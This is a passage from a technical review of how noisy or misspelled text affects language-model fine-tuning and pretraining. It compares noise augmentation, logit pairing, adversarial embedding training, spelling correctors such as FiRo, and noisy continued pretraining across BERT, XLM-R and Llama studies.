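*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on sets in which 20% to 40% of the data was noisy. Typos affected about a tenth of the words in a noisy text. This light noise did little harm to performance on clean test text. Llama-2-7B's accuracy in classifying reviews changed by at most 0.3 points, and its question-answering score was 85.7 after training on clean data and between 83.7 and 86.9 after training on noisy data.

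The hidden states of the two kinds of model differed mainly in the later layers, where probes found most of the information about the task. Attention patterns changed little. Wrong labels altered the hidden states more than typos did, and reduced accuracy far more.

These comparisons used only clean test text, so they show where noisy training changes a model but not whether the model then represents "studebt" more like "student". Issam and colleagues came closer to testing this directly. After fine-tuning on grammatical errors, their translation models represented wrong and correct words almost identically. Training on noisy examples can therefore make representations more similar even when the loss doesn't explicitly require it, at least for errors that leave the words correctly spelled.

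### Penalizing changes in the output

A developer can also penalize the model directly for treating two versions of a text differently. Sengupta and colleagues tested this with logit pairing, which compares the scores a model computes before converting them into probabilities. They added a penalty to the usual training:

penalty = (1/*K*ᵢ) Σ ‖*I*(*x*) − *I*(*x̃*)‖ + (1/*K*ₛ) Σ ‖*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x̃*)‖,

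where *x* is a clean request and *x̃* its noisy version, *I* gives the scores for the possible intents and *S* the scores for the slot labels. The sums run over the *K*ᵢ pairs of requests and *K*ₛ pairs of slot values in a batch.

The penalty also counts differences that have no effect on the answer. Suppose a model gives two intents the scores 4 and 1 for a clean request. If the noisy version gets 2 and 3, the model chooses the wrong intent and the penalty is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8. If it gets 6 and 3, the penalty is again 2.8, but the probabilities are the same as for the clean request, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. A penalty on the probabilities, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, avoids this problem.

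Logit pairing added nothing to noise augmentation in this test. The table shows the average improvement over plain BERT, in points.

| Training | ATIS intents | ATIS slots | SNIPS intents | SNIPS slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 8.3 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| With logit pairing | 5.9 | 11.9 | 13.1 | 14.8 |

The comparison on ATIS may not be quite fair, because logit pairing may have been tested with a weaker, untuned noise mixture. Its scores are very close to that mixture's, and the paper mentions combining the two. But logit pairing brought no average gain over the weaker mixture either.

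The penalty adds little because augmentation already trains the model to give the clean and noisy versions of a text the same correct label, which makes their outputs similar. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found much the same in search, where matching clean and misspelled queries improved on augmentation alone by less than a point. A penalty may be more useful where labels are scarce, since it needs only pairs of texts without labels.

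Like distribution matching, logit pairing constrains only the outputs, and Sengupta and colleagues didn't measure the hidden states.

### Worst-case changes to the input vectors

FreeLB and SMART, two fine-tuning methods from around 2020, don't alter the text at all. They add a small change *δ* to the vectors that the model looks up for its tokens, and search for the change that does the most harm. In simplified form, FreeLB minimizes

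max *L*(*f*(*X* + *δ*), *y*) over all ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where *X* contains the input vectors, *y* is the correct label, *L* is the usual loss and *ε* limits the size of the change. SMART keeps the usual loss and adds a penalty on the change in the output:

*L*(*f*(*X*), *y*) + *λ* max *D*(*f*(*X* + *δ*), *f*(*X*)) over all ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here *D* measures the difference between the two outputs, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Both methods find a harmful *δ* by following the gradient for a few steps, which slows training.

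For a small *ε*, the worst-case loss is approximately *L* + *ε*‖∇*L*‖, where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input vectors. If the gradient has a length of 3 and *ε* is 0.1, the worst change raises the loss by about 0.3. Training on the worst-case loss therefore flattens the loss around each clean text.

A typo is rarely a small change of this kind. No *δ* can turn the single token for "student" into the three tokens for "studebt", and even a typo that keeps the number of tokens the same usually replaces a vector with an unrelated one. Garg and Beck's measurements also suggest that flatness near the clean text isn't enough, because failures and recoveries differed mainly further from it, towards the corrupted state.

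Gains against small vector changes are not evidence of gains against typos. Training against vector changes may help with typos by making a model less sensitive in general, but that has to be tested on misspelled text. Training on misspelled examples addresses typos more directly.

### Correcting the text first

Belinkov and Bisk also tried correcting human errors in text with Google's spelling checkers before translating it with Google Translate. They accepted the first suggestion for every mistake the checkers found.

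| Language | Clean | With errors | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Correction recovered 18% of the lost BLEU score in French and 32% in German, but it made the Czech translations slightly worse. For Czech words, the checker often listed many grammatical forms, and the first was often wrong. Many of the French errors were words that sound like the intended one or have the wrong ending. A checker that processes each word separately misses these errors when they are correctly spelled.

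Later correctors were built to protect language models. In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues proposed a small neural network that recognises each word from its first letter, its last letter and the unordered letters between them, then passes the recognised word to the task model. Nguyen and Chen (2023) tested a version with a 10,000-word vocabulary in *FiRo*. When the network doesn't recognise a word, it can either replace the word with an "unknown" symbol, which removes rare words, including most names, or leave it unchanged, which also lets typos through.

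Jones and colleagues' robust encodings group similar words and replace every word in a group with the same one. In Nguyen and Chen's example, a sentence about a television host's heart attack, the encoding changed "host" to "heart", "minor" to "mother" and "Los" to "less". The task model trains on the encoded text, so it can learn what "heart" stands for even though the result looks absurd. However, the model can no longer tell apart the words within a group. It also needs retraining, so a developer can't simply add the encoding to a finished system.

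Nguyen and Chen's own corrector, FiRo, considers only words that are at most one edit away from the word it reads. For "studebt", the list would contain "student" and few other words, if any. FiRo computes a vector *h* for each word from its letters and mixes in the two neighbouring words:

*c*ᵢ = *αh*ᵢ + ½(1 − *α*)(*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *h*ᵢ₊₁),

where training sets *α*. It then picks the candidate whose vector has the largest dot product with *c*ᵢ. Each list has fewer than 100 candidates, but together the lists cover a vocabulary of 100,000 words, so FiRo can keep many rare words that the smaller network would lose.

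Using only the two neighbours limits how far an error can spread. When the researchers used attention over the nearby words or the whole sentence instead, the task model became less robust. However, the candidates are restricted to one edit, so the right word usually won't be among them when a word has two typos.

Nguyen and Chen tested the correctors with BERT on six classification tasks, using a program that searched for the most harmful typos in up to seven words. FiRo gave better accuracy than the word-recognition network in every setting, and also did better than further training BERT on misspelled examples. Robust encodings outperformed FiRo only when the noise was heavy and the program could test its typos against the corrector. For finding names in sentences, FiRo scored best at every noise level, while robust encodings and the "unknown" symbol did poorly because they destroyed many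 of the names.

### When a corrector changes correct words

A corrector can do harm because most words in an ordinary text are already right. Suppose a share *p* of the words contains typos, and the corrector fixes a share *r* of those but also changes a share *q* of the correct words. The share of wrong words afterwards is

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

Correction reduces the number of wrong words only if *q* < *pr*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of words with typos, *r* is the fraction of those typos the corrector fixes, and *q* is the fraction of correct words it changes. On text without typos, every change is a mistake. If 2% of the words have typos and the corrector fixes 46% of them, it must change fewer than about one in a hundred correct words.

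Nguyen and Chen tested typo correction on more than 53,000 texts with real typos from GitHub, and their results show how hard it is. They report precision, the share of changes that were right, and recall, the share of typos fixed. Assuming the usual definitions, these two figures give the number of right and wrong changes for every 100 typos.

| Corrector | Typos fixed | Wrong changes |
|---|---|---|
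| Word recognition with "unknown" symbol | 29 | about 360 |
| Word recognition, unknown words unchanged | 30 | 68 |
| FiRo | 46 | 44 |

A wrong change is either a failed attempt to fix a typo or damage to a correct word. With the "unknown" symbol, at most 71 of the wrong changes could have been failed attempts, so the corrector must have damaged nearly 300 correct words while fixing 29 typos. Text from software projects is a hard test for these systems because it is full of technical terms and they were trained on general English. Even so, FiRo made almost as many wrong changes as right ones.

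Nguyen and Chen also measured how well each method preserves a text. For each sentence, they made ten versions with more and more typos, ran them and the original through the corrector, and collected the outputs in a set *Z*. Robustness is

(|*Z*| + 1 − number of different outputs) / |*Z*|,

which is 1 if all the outputs are identical. Fidelity is the average share of output words that match the original sentence. The two figures are useful only together, because a corrector that turned every text into the same sentence would have perfect robustness.

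| Method | Fidelity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust encodings | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Word recognition with "unknown" symbol | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| FiRo | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Fidelity counts all changed words equally, but a wrong correction can do more harm than a typo. A typo usually leaves clues to the intended word, but if a corrector changes "minor" to "mother", the task model receives an ordinary word with no sign that anything is wrong. The better the task model handles typos without correction, the more precise a corrector has to be to improve its answers.

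### Correction by a language model

A large language model can use the whole text to work out what a word should be. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, asking the model to correct an instruction before following it worked much better than aligning its hidden states for character errors, but slightly worse for whole-word errors.

The extra step takes time and computation. FiRo can only swap a word for a similar one, whereas a language model might rephrase a question or replace an unusual name with a familiar one. Developers can reduce this risk by correcting only texts that seem to contain errors, and they should measure accuracy on clean text with the corrector on.

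A corrector affects the task model's hidden states only through the text it produces. If it restores the original text exactly, the model receives the same tokens and computes the same hidden states in every layer, apart from tiny numerical differences. If it picks a wrong word, the model computes the hidden states of a different sentence. No corrector can reliably undo an error that leaves the text sensible, as in Nguyen and Chen's example, where one wrong letter turns "Tom" into "Tim".

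## Noise in pretraining compared with noise in fine-tuning

Most studies of noisy training add noise at only one stage, and their models, tasks and typos differ too much to show which stage is better. A direct comparison needs four versions of the same model: one with no added noise, one with noise in pretraining, one with noise in fine-tuning, and one with both. The gain from using both should be close to the sum of the separate gains if the model learns different things at the two stages, and smaller if it learns the same thing.

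Zhuang and colleagues used this design in their search experiment, and typos in pretraining helped more than typos in retrieval training. In studies of other tasks, noise has more often helped more when added during fine-tuning. In all these experiments, "pretraining" means continued pretraining of a finished model, because training four models from scratch would take far more compute.

### English requests

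Sengupta and colleagues trained all four versions of BERT before deciding to concentrate on noise in fine-tuning. They continued BERT's masked-word pretraining for 9,500 steps on books and Wikipedia text with artificial misspellings at a rate of 5%, and used a rate of 20% in fine-tuning. The table shows slot F1 scores on requests with human misspellings.

| Test | Neither | Pretraining noise | Task-stage noise | Both |
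|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 86.5 | 86.8 | 94.6 | 94.5 |
| SNIPS | 91.2 | 91.9 | 95.3 | 95.1 |

On the ATIS dataset, adding noise during fine-tuning recovered 89% of the performance lost to misspellings, while adding it during pretraining recovered 3%. Adding noise at both stages was no better than adding it during fine-tuning alone.

The comparison favours fine-tuning, because the noise rate was four times as high there as in pretraining. The pretraining task may also matter, because most of Zhuang and colleagues' gain seemed to come from training the model to restore misspelled words, which ordinary masked-word prediction doesn't do.

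### Sentence pairs from Wikipedia's edit history

Adding noise during fine-tuning is harder when a developer has no labelled examples in the users' language. Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual masked-word model, on English examples only and tested it in up to six languages, including German, French and Hindi.

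Robust Contrastive Pretraining uses natural errors instead of artificial noise. When a Wikipedia editor corrects a sentence, the page history keeps both versions, which gives a pair of corrupted and clean sentences. The researchers collected such pairs in eight languages and added sentences from Lang-8, a site where native speakers rewrite what learners have written. Many pairs differ in wording as well as spelling. For example, one learner's "I'm getting to feel better" became "I'm starting to feel better".

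The loss has three parts:

*L* = *L*_contrastive + *L*_noisy + *L*_original.

The contrastive part of the loss pulls the average token vectors of the noisy and corrected versions of a sentence together and pushes those of other sentences away. The other two parts are ordinary masked-word losses, one on each version, and they keep the model from losing what it learned in its original training. Comparing this model with a second one trained without the contrastive part shows what that part adds.

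For the task stage, the researchers added several kinds of artificial noise, including typos, capitals and abbreviations, to the English examples. For the tests, they replaced up to four words per sentence with errors from the edit histories. They kept only languages in which experts judged about 95% of the results realistic. The table shows scores on this noisy text, averaged over languages and five fine-tuning runs.

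| Task | Neither | Task-stage noise | Noisy pretraining | Noisy pretraining with contrastive term | Contrastive pretraining and task-stage noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiATIS++, intents | 89.65 | 91.26 | 93.10 | 93.80 | 94.57 |
| MultiATIS++, slots | 62.30 | 74.62 | 67.47 | 67.45 | 80.68 |
| MultiSNIPS, intents | 90.46 | 91.60 | 93.98 | 93.79 | 94.53 |
| MultiSNIPS, slots | 61.63 | 66.44 | 66.67 | 67.69 | 70.20 |
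| Names in sentences | 69.48 | – | 72.32 | 72.37 | – |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 74.38 | – | 74.83 | 75.06 | – |

Adding the contrastive term to noisy pretraining raised scores by 0.3 points on average, though scores fell slightly on two of the six measures. The gain may have been small partly because the groups of negatives were small. The researchers built each batch of 2,048 sentences from groups of eight per graphics processor. Unless they pooled the groups when computing the loss, the model had to pick each sentence's partner from only a handful of candidates, an easy task from which it learns little.

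Pretraining noise helped more with intents, fine-tuning noise helped much more with slots in flight requests, and the two helped about equally with slots in MultiSNIPS. Unlike in the English-only study, the gains from the two stages largely added up. On the flight-request slots, contrastive pretraining alone added 5.2 points, fine-tuning noise alone added 12.3, and the two together added 18.4. The study doesn't combine fine-tuning noise with noisy pretraining that lacks the contrastive term, so that term could have contributed more to the combined result than it did without fine-tuning noise.

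The pretraining noise also came from the same source as the test errors and covered the test languages, while the task-stage noise was artificial and in English. This difference should favour pretraining, so the large effect of task-stage noise on flight-request slots is more impressive.

### How much of the gain has to do with noise?

Scores on clean text rose too, so noise can't account for all of the improvement. This table compares the original XLM-R with the best version on each task.

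| Task | Clean text | Noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| MultiATIS++, intents | 90.68 → 95.32 | 89.65 → 94.57 |
| MultiATIS++, slots | 71.45 → 84.07 | 62.30 → 80.68 |
| MultiSNIPS, intents | 92.93 → 95.66 | 90.46 → 94.53 |
| MultiSNIPS, slots | 68.01 → 74.39 | 61.63 → 70.20 |
| Names in sentences | 74.14 → 76.34 | 69.48 → 72.37 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 76.69 → 76.75 | 74.38 → 75.06 |

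On five of the six measures, the gain on clean text was at least two thirds of the gain on noisy text. The clearest case is identifying the intent of flight requests. Errors had lowered the original model's score by only one point, but noisy pretraining without the contrastive term added 3.5 points.

The original model often gave ordinary words slot labels such as city or airline. After contrastive pretraining with task-stage noise, these errors fell from 413 to 33 in noisy French requests and from 334 to 22 in clean ones. A model fine-tuned only on English seems to have trouble telling which foreign words need a label, and extra training on French sentences may help with that whether or not the sentences contain errors. Cooper Stickland and colleagues conclude that the method mostly improves the model's representations in general.

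They didn't train a version on the corrected sentences alone, which would have separated the two effects. Srivastava and Chiang did include clean training in their dialect experiments with Llama-2-7B, and it produced about two thirds of the benefit without any noise. But some of the improvement here is specific to noise. Retention on flight-request slots rose from 87% to 96%, and the gap between clean and noisy scores narrowed on all six measures.

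### Extra layers for misspelled words

The "studebt" example comes from Srivastava and Chiang's earlier experiment, *BERTwich* (2023). They argue that a model has to learn that "stud", "eb" and "t" together mean "student", and that it can learn this more easily in new layers than by changing its existing ones. They added blank layers to BERT's original 12, placing one below, one above, one on each side (the sandwich in the name) or two above.

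They then continued the masked-word pretraining of each model, and of an unmodified BERT, on about a tenth of Wikipedia. Each letter had a 5% chance of an error, so about 23% of five-letter words contained at least one. They fine-tuned every model on two copies of the task data, one clean and one with errors in 0% to 40% of its letters. At 40%, about 92% of five-letter words contained an error.

The English task was to classify film reviews in which every word had one neighbouring-key typo as positive or negative. The German task was to identify the purpose of a request. The models learned it from standard German and were tested on two dialects they had never trained on. The table shows average accuracy over five fine-tuning runs. Where fine-tuning included noise, the noise level was 40%.

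| Test | Neither | Noisy pretraining | Fine-tuning noise | Both | Both, best version with added layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews with typos | 51.5 | 56.4 | 65.6 | 73.6 | 74.7 |
| South Tyrolean requests | 79.9 | 81.6 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 97.9 |
| Swiss German requests | 59.7 | 72.4 | 87.9 | 85.0 | 85.9 |

On the English reviews, where guessing gives about 50%, fine-tuning noise added 14.1 points and noisy pretraining added 4.9. Together they added 22.1, more than the sum of the two. The original model scored close to the level of guessing, so it may have needed a lot of help before any improvement showed in its answers.

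When the fine-tuning data was noisy, noisy pretraining made almost no difference for South Tyrolean and lowered accuracy for Swiss German. Swiss German accuracy peaked at 90.1% with fine-tuning noise alone, applied to 30% of letters, while no model with noisy pretraining exceeded 86.6% at any setting. But when the fine-tuning data was clean, noisy pretraining raised Swiss German accuracy by 12.7 points.

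The added layers contributed little in English, where their one-point advantage is within the margin of error. Their advantage on South Tyrolean is larger, but its 2.8 points amount to about eight of the 300 test requests, and the table shows the best of four designs. The researchers also pretrained each model only once, so some of the differences between designs may come from chance in pretraining, which repeating the fine-tuning can't reveal.

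### A repeated row in the clean scores

Srivastava and Chiang report that their models performed about as well as ordinary BERT on clean text. This was true in German, where every score was 97% or higher. In English, however, BERT scored lower with noisy pretraining (88.5% to 89.1%) than without it (91.0% to 91.6%), with the exact score depending on the fine-tuning noise.

The sandwich model's reported scores, 90.5% to 91.4%, were probably copied from another row by mistake. All five scores and their margins of error are identical to those of the model with a single layer on top and no noisy pretraining, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The other three models with added layers and noisy pretraining scored lower, from 88.0% to 89.2%, and the sandwich model's true scores were probably similar.

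Noisy pretraining therefore seems to have lowered accuracy on clean English reviews by about two points. With 40% noise in fine-tuning, noisy pretraining lowered BERT's clean accuracy by 2.3 points and raised its accuracy on misspelled reviews by 8.0. It would improve average accuracy only if more than about 22% of reviews had a typo in every word, which is far worse than typical user text.

The pretraining setup, rather than the noise, may have caused the loss. The pretraining used only Wikipedia text, in batches of eight, the batch size that Kojima and colleagues blamed for Llama 3's losses. Training another version the same way on clean Wikipedia text would have shown how much of the loss came from the setup alone.

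### Closer vectors without better answers

Before fine-tuning, the same experiment measured how similarly each model represents a correct word and its misspelled version. Each word's vector is the average of its token vectors. The table compares the cosine similarity in the top layer with accuracy on the misspelled English reviews after fine-tuning.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Accuracy, clean fine-tuning | Accuracy, 40% fine-tuning noise |
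|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no noisy pretraining | 0.24 | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| BERT, noisy pretraining | 0.54 | 56.4 | 73.6 |
| With one layer below | 0.57 | 57.1 | 74.7 |
| With one layer above | 0.52 | 56.7 | 73.0 |
| With one layer on each side | 0.70 | 59.7 | 73.8 |
| With two layers above | 0.77 | 58.2 | 73.1 |

Noisy pretraining raised both similarity and accuracy. Among the five models with noisy pretraining, similarity ranged from 0.52 to 0.77, but accuracy after noisy fine-tuning stayed between 73.0% and 74.7%, and the model with the highest similarity was among the least accurate. After clean fine-tuning, the two models with the highest similarity were the most accurate, but the margins of error overlap. Fine-tuning on misspelled examples may teach all the models to use whatever information their vectors contain, so that the initial similarity no longer affects accuracy.

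In the dialect results too, higher accuracy did not require greater similarity. Noisy pretraining left the similarity between standard and Swiss German sentences at 0.70, yet accuracy after clean fine-tuning rose from 59.7% to 72.4%. For South Tyrolean, the model with two layers added on top had a lower similarity than BERT with noisy pretraining and no added layers (0.69 against 0.78), but it was more accurate after fine-tuning with 40% noise (97.2% against 95.1%).

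None of these similarity scores is compared with a baseline from unrelated words or sentences. A new top layer could move all vectors closer together, which would raise the cosine similarity without making "studebt" any easier to recognise.

In later work on Llama-2-7B, Srivastava and Chiang found a closer link between gains in dialect accuracy and gains in similarity between standard and dialect text. The correlation was 0.81 when continued pretraining included character noise, but weak and not statistically significant when the training text was clean. Differences between languages could explain part of the strong correlation. German gained the most in both respects, while Arabic started with high similarity and had less room to gain.

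### Does fine-tuning undo what pretraining taught?

The accuracy results suggest that some of the invariance learned in pretraining usually survives ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on clean data, noisy pretraining still raised scores by 4.9 points on misspelled English reviews, 12.7 on Swiss German and 13.2 in Zhuang and colleagues' search test. The exception is Sengupta and colleagues' experiment, where the gain was less than a point. Their pretraining may have taught the model little invariance, or fine-tuning may have erased it. It is impossible to tell which from their scores.

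If fine-tuning does erase robustness, changing fewer weights should preserve more of it. *BERTwich* compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains fewer weights. With clean fine-tuning data, the gains from noisy pretraining were larger under LoRA in all three tests, at 7.2 points against 4.9 in English, 5.6 against 1.7 in South Tyrolean and 13.4 against 12.7 in Swiss German. However, the differences between the two methods are small compared with the variation between runs.

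Research on forgetting in general gives some idea of what to expect. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes fine-tuned models as drifting steadily away from their pretrained state, and further when the training includes worst-case changes to the input, partly because such training takes longer. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) separates a model's behaviour from its representations. Fine-tuned models soon stopped using deleted rules in the text they wrote, but lost the ability to interpret those rules in context only after much longer training.

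If typos work the same way, a model could get worse at answering misspelled questions after fine-tuning on clean text while still representing "studebt" much like "student". A little fine-tuning on noisy text might then restore its accuracy. Measuring the similarity of clean and misspelled words before and after fine-tuning on clean text would test this, but *BERTwich* measured it only before.

Developers may also be able to make a skill harder to erase. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that mixing a small amount of data from a later training stage into pretraining helped models retain what they learned from that data when they were fine-tuned further. For noise, this would mean including some misspelled task examples in pretraining as well as when fine-tuning on the task. The paper covers abilities such as following instructions and coding,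 so it is unknown whether the approach works for typos.

### Chat models and their base versions

Studies of next-word models have varied noise at one stage at a time. Kojima and colleagues, like Srivastava and Chiang, added it only in continued pretraining. Tao and colleagues tried both stages, but in separate experiments. Any judgment about which stage works better in these models therefore still relies on results from BERT and XLM-R.

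Developers often publish a model both before and after training it as an assistant, which allows an indirect test of whether the handling of noise learned in pretraining survives later training. Tao and colleagues measured how far the next-word probabilities moved when they replaced 10% of characters. The Jensen–Shannon divergence rose from 0.241 for Llama-2-7B to 0.262 for its chat version, and from 0.266 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.318 for its instruction-tuned version.

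After assistant training, sensitivity to typos rose by 9% in one pair and 20% in the other. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning raises scores on clean text but doesn't reduce the drop caused by typos. But assistant training changes how a model distributes its probabilities in general, which could raise the divergence even if the model understood misspelled words as well as before. The comparison also covers only two pairs.

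Fine-tuning can instead bring out an ability that pretraining created. In *Broken Tokens?*, the base models that replied in garbled spelling to oddly split text still seemed to understand it, and fine-tuning let them answer fluently. Across 20 tests with randomly split text, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual score, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%.

The researchers varied the fine-tuning to find out why, and concluded that the key was presenting the instruction and the response as separate conversational turns. A base model continues the text it is given, including its apparent mistakes, but a model that has learned to answer in its own turn doesn't need to copy the user's style. The fine-tuning data contained no deliberate noise, so training on clean text can improve how a model responds to odd input, though it may not change how the model represents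 that input.

### Data, labels and computing time

Adding noise in pretraining requires a large amount of text but no labels. Programs can add artificial errors to any text, but natural pairs of noisy and clean text are scarce in some languages. Cooper Stickland and colleagues had about 13 million sentences for German and about 100,000 for Hindi. Hindi still improved the most on noisy text, perhaps because its scores started lowest.

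Developers who add noise during fine-tuning reuse the labels of the clean examples, which works only if the errors don't change the right answer. When Cooper Stickland and colleagues built their noisy tests, experts noticed that heavy noise sometimes changed whether one sentence followed from another. Developers also need labelled examples to corrupt, and many languages have none. In the same study, adding noise to English examples helped with other languages, so developers may still be able to use the method without labels in the target language.

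| Method | Extra training | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Contrastive Pretraining | 25,000 steps, about 51 million sentences counting repeats | 4 V100 processors |
| *BERTwich* pretraining | about a tenth of Wikipedia, 2.9 days | 1 A10 processor |
| Task-stage noise, MultiATIS++ | 18,000 examples instead of 5,000, for 20 passes instead of 80 | not stated |
| Task-stage noise, MultiSNIPS | 72,000 examples instead of 13,000, for 10 passes instead of 40 | not stated |

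Larger task sets don't necessarily take longer to train on. Cooper Stickland and colleagues also reduced the number of passes over the data, so the model processed about 360,000 flight requests instead of 400,000. For MultiSNIPS the total rose from 520,000 to 720,000, which is still far below 51 million sentences.

A developer does noisy pretraining once and can then use the model for many tasks, while adding noise during fine-tuning takes extra time for each task. The *BERTwich* run took about 70 hours. If noisy copies added one hour to the fine-tuning for each task, and both methods worked equally well, noisy pretraining would save time only for someone with more than about 70 tasks. Noisy pretraining makes more sense for a company that releases a model for others to adapt, or for a developer who can't corrupt the task data.
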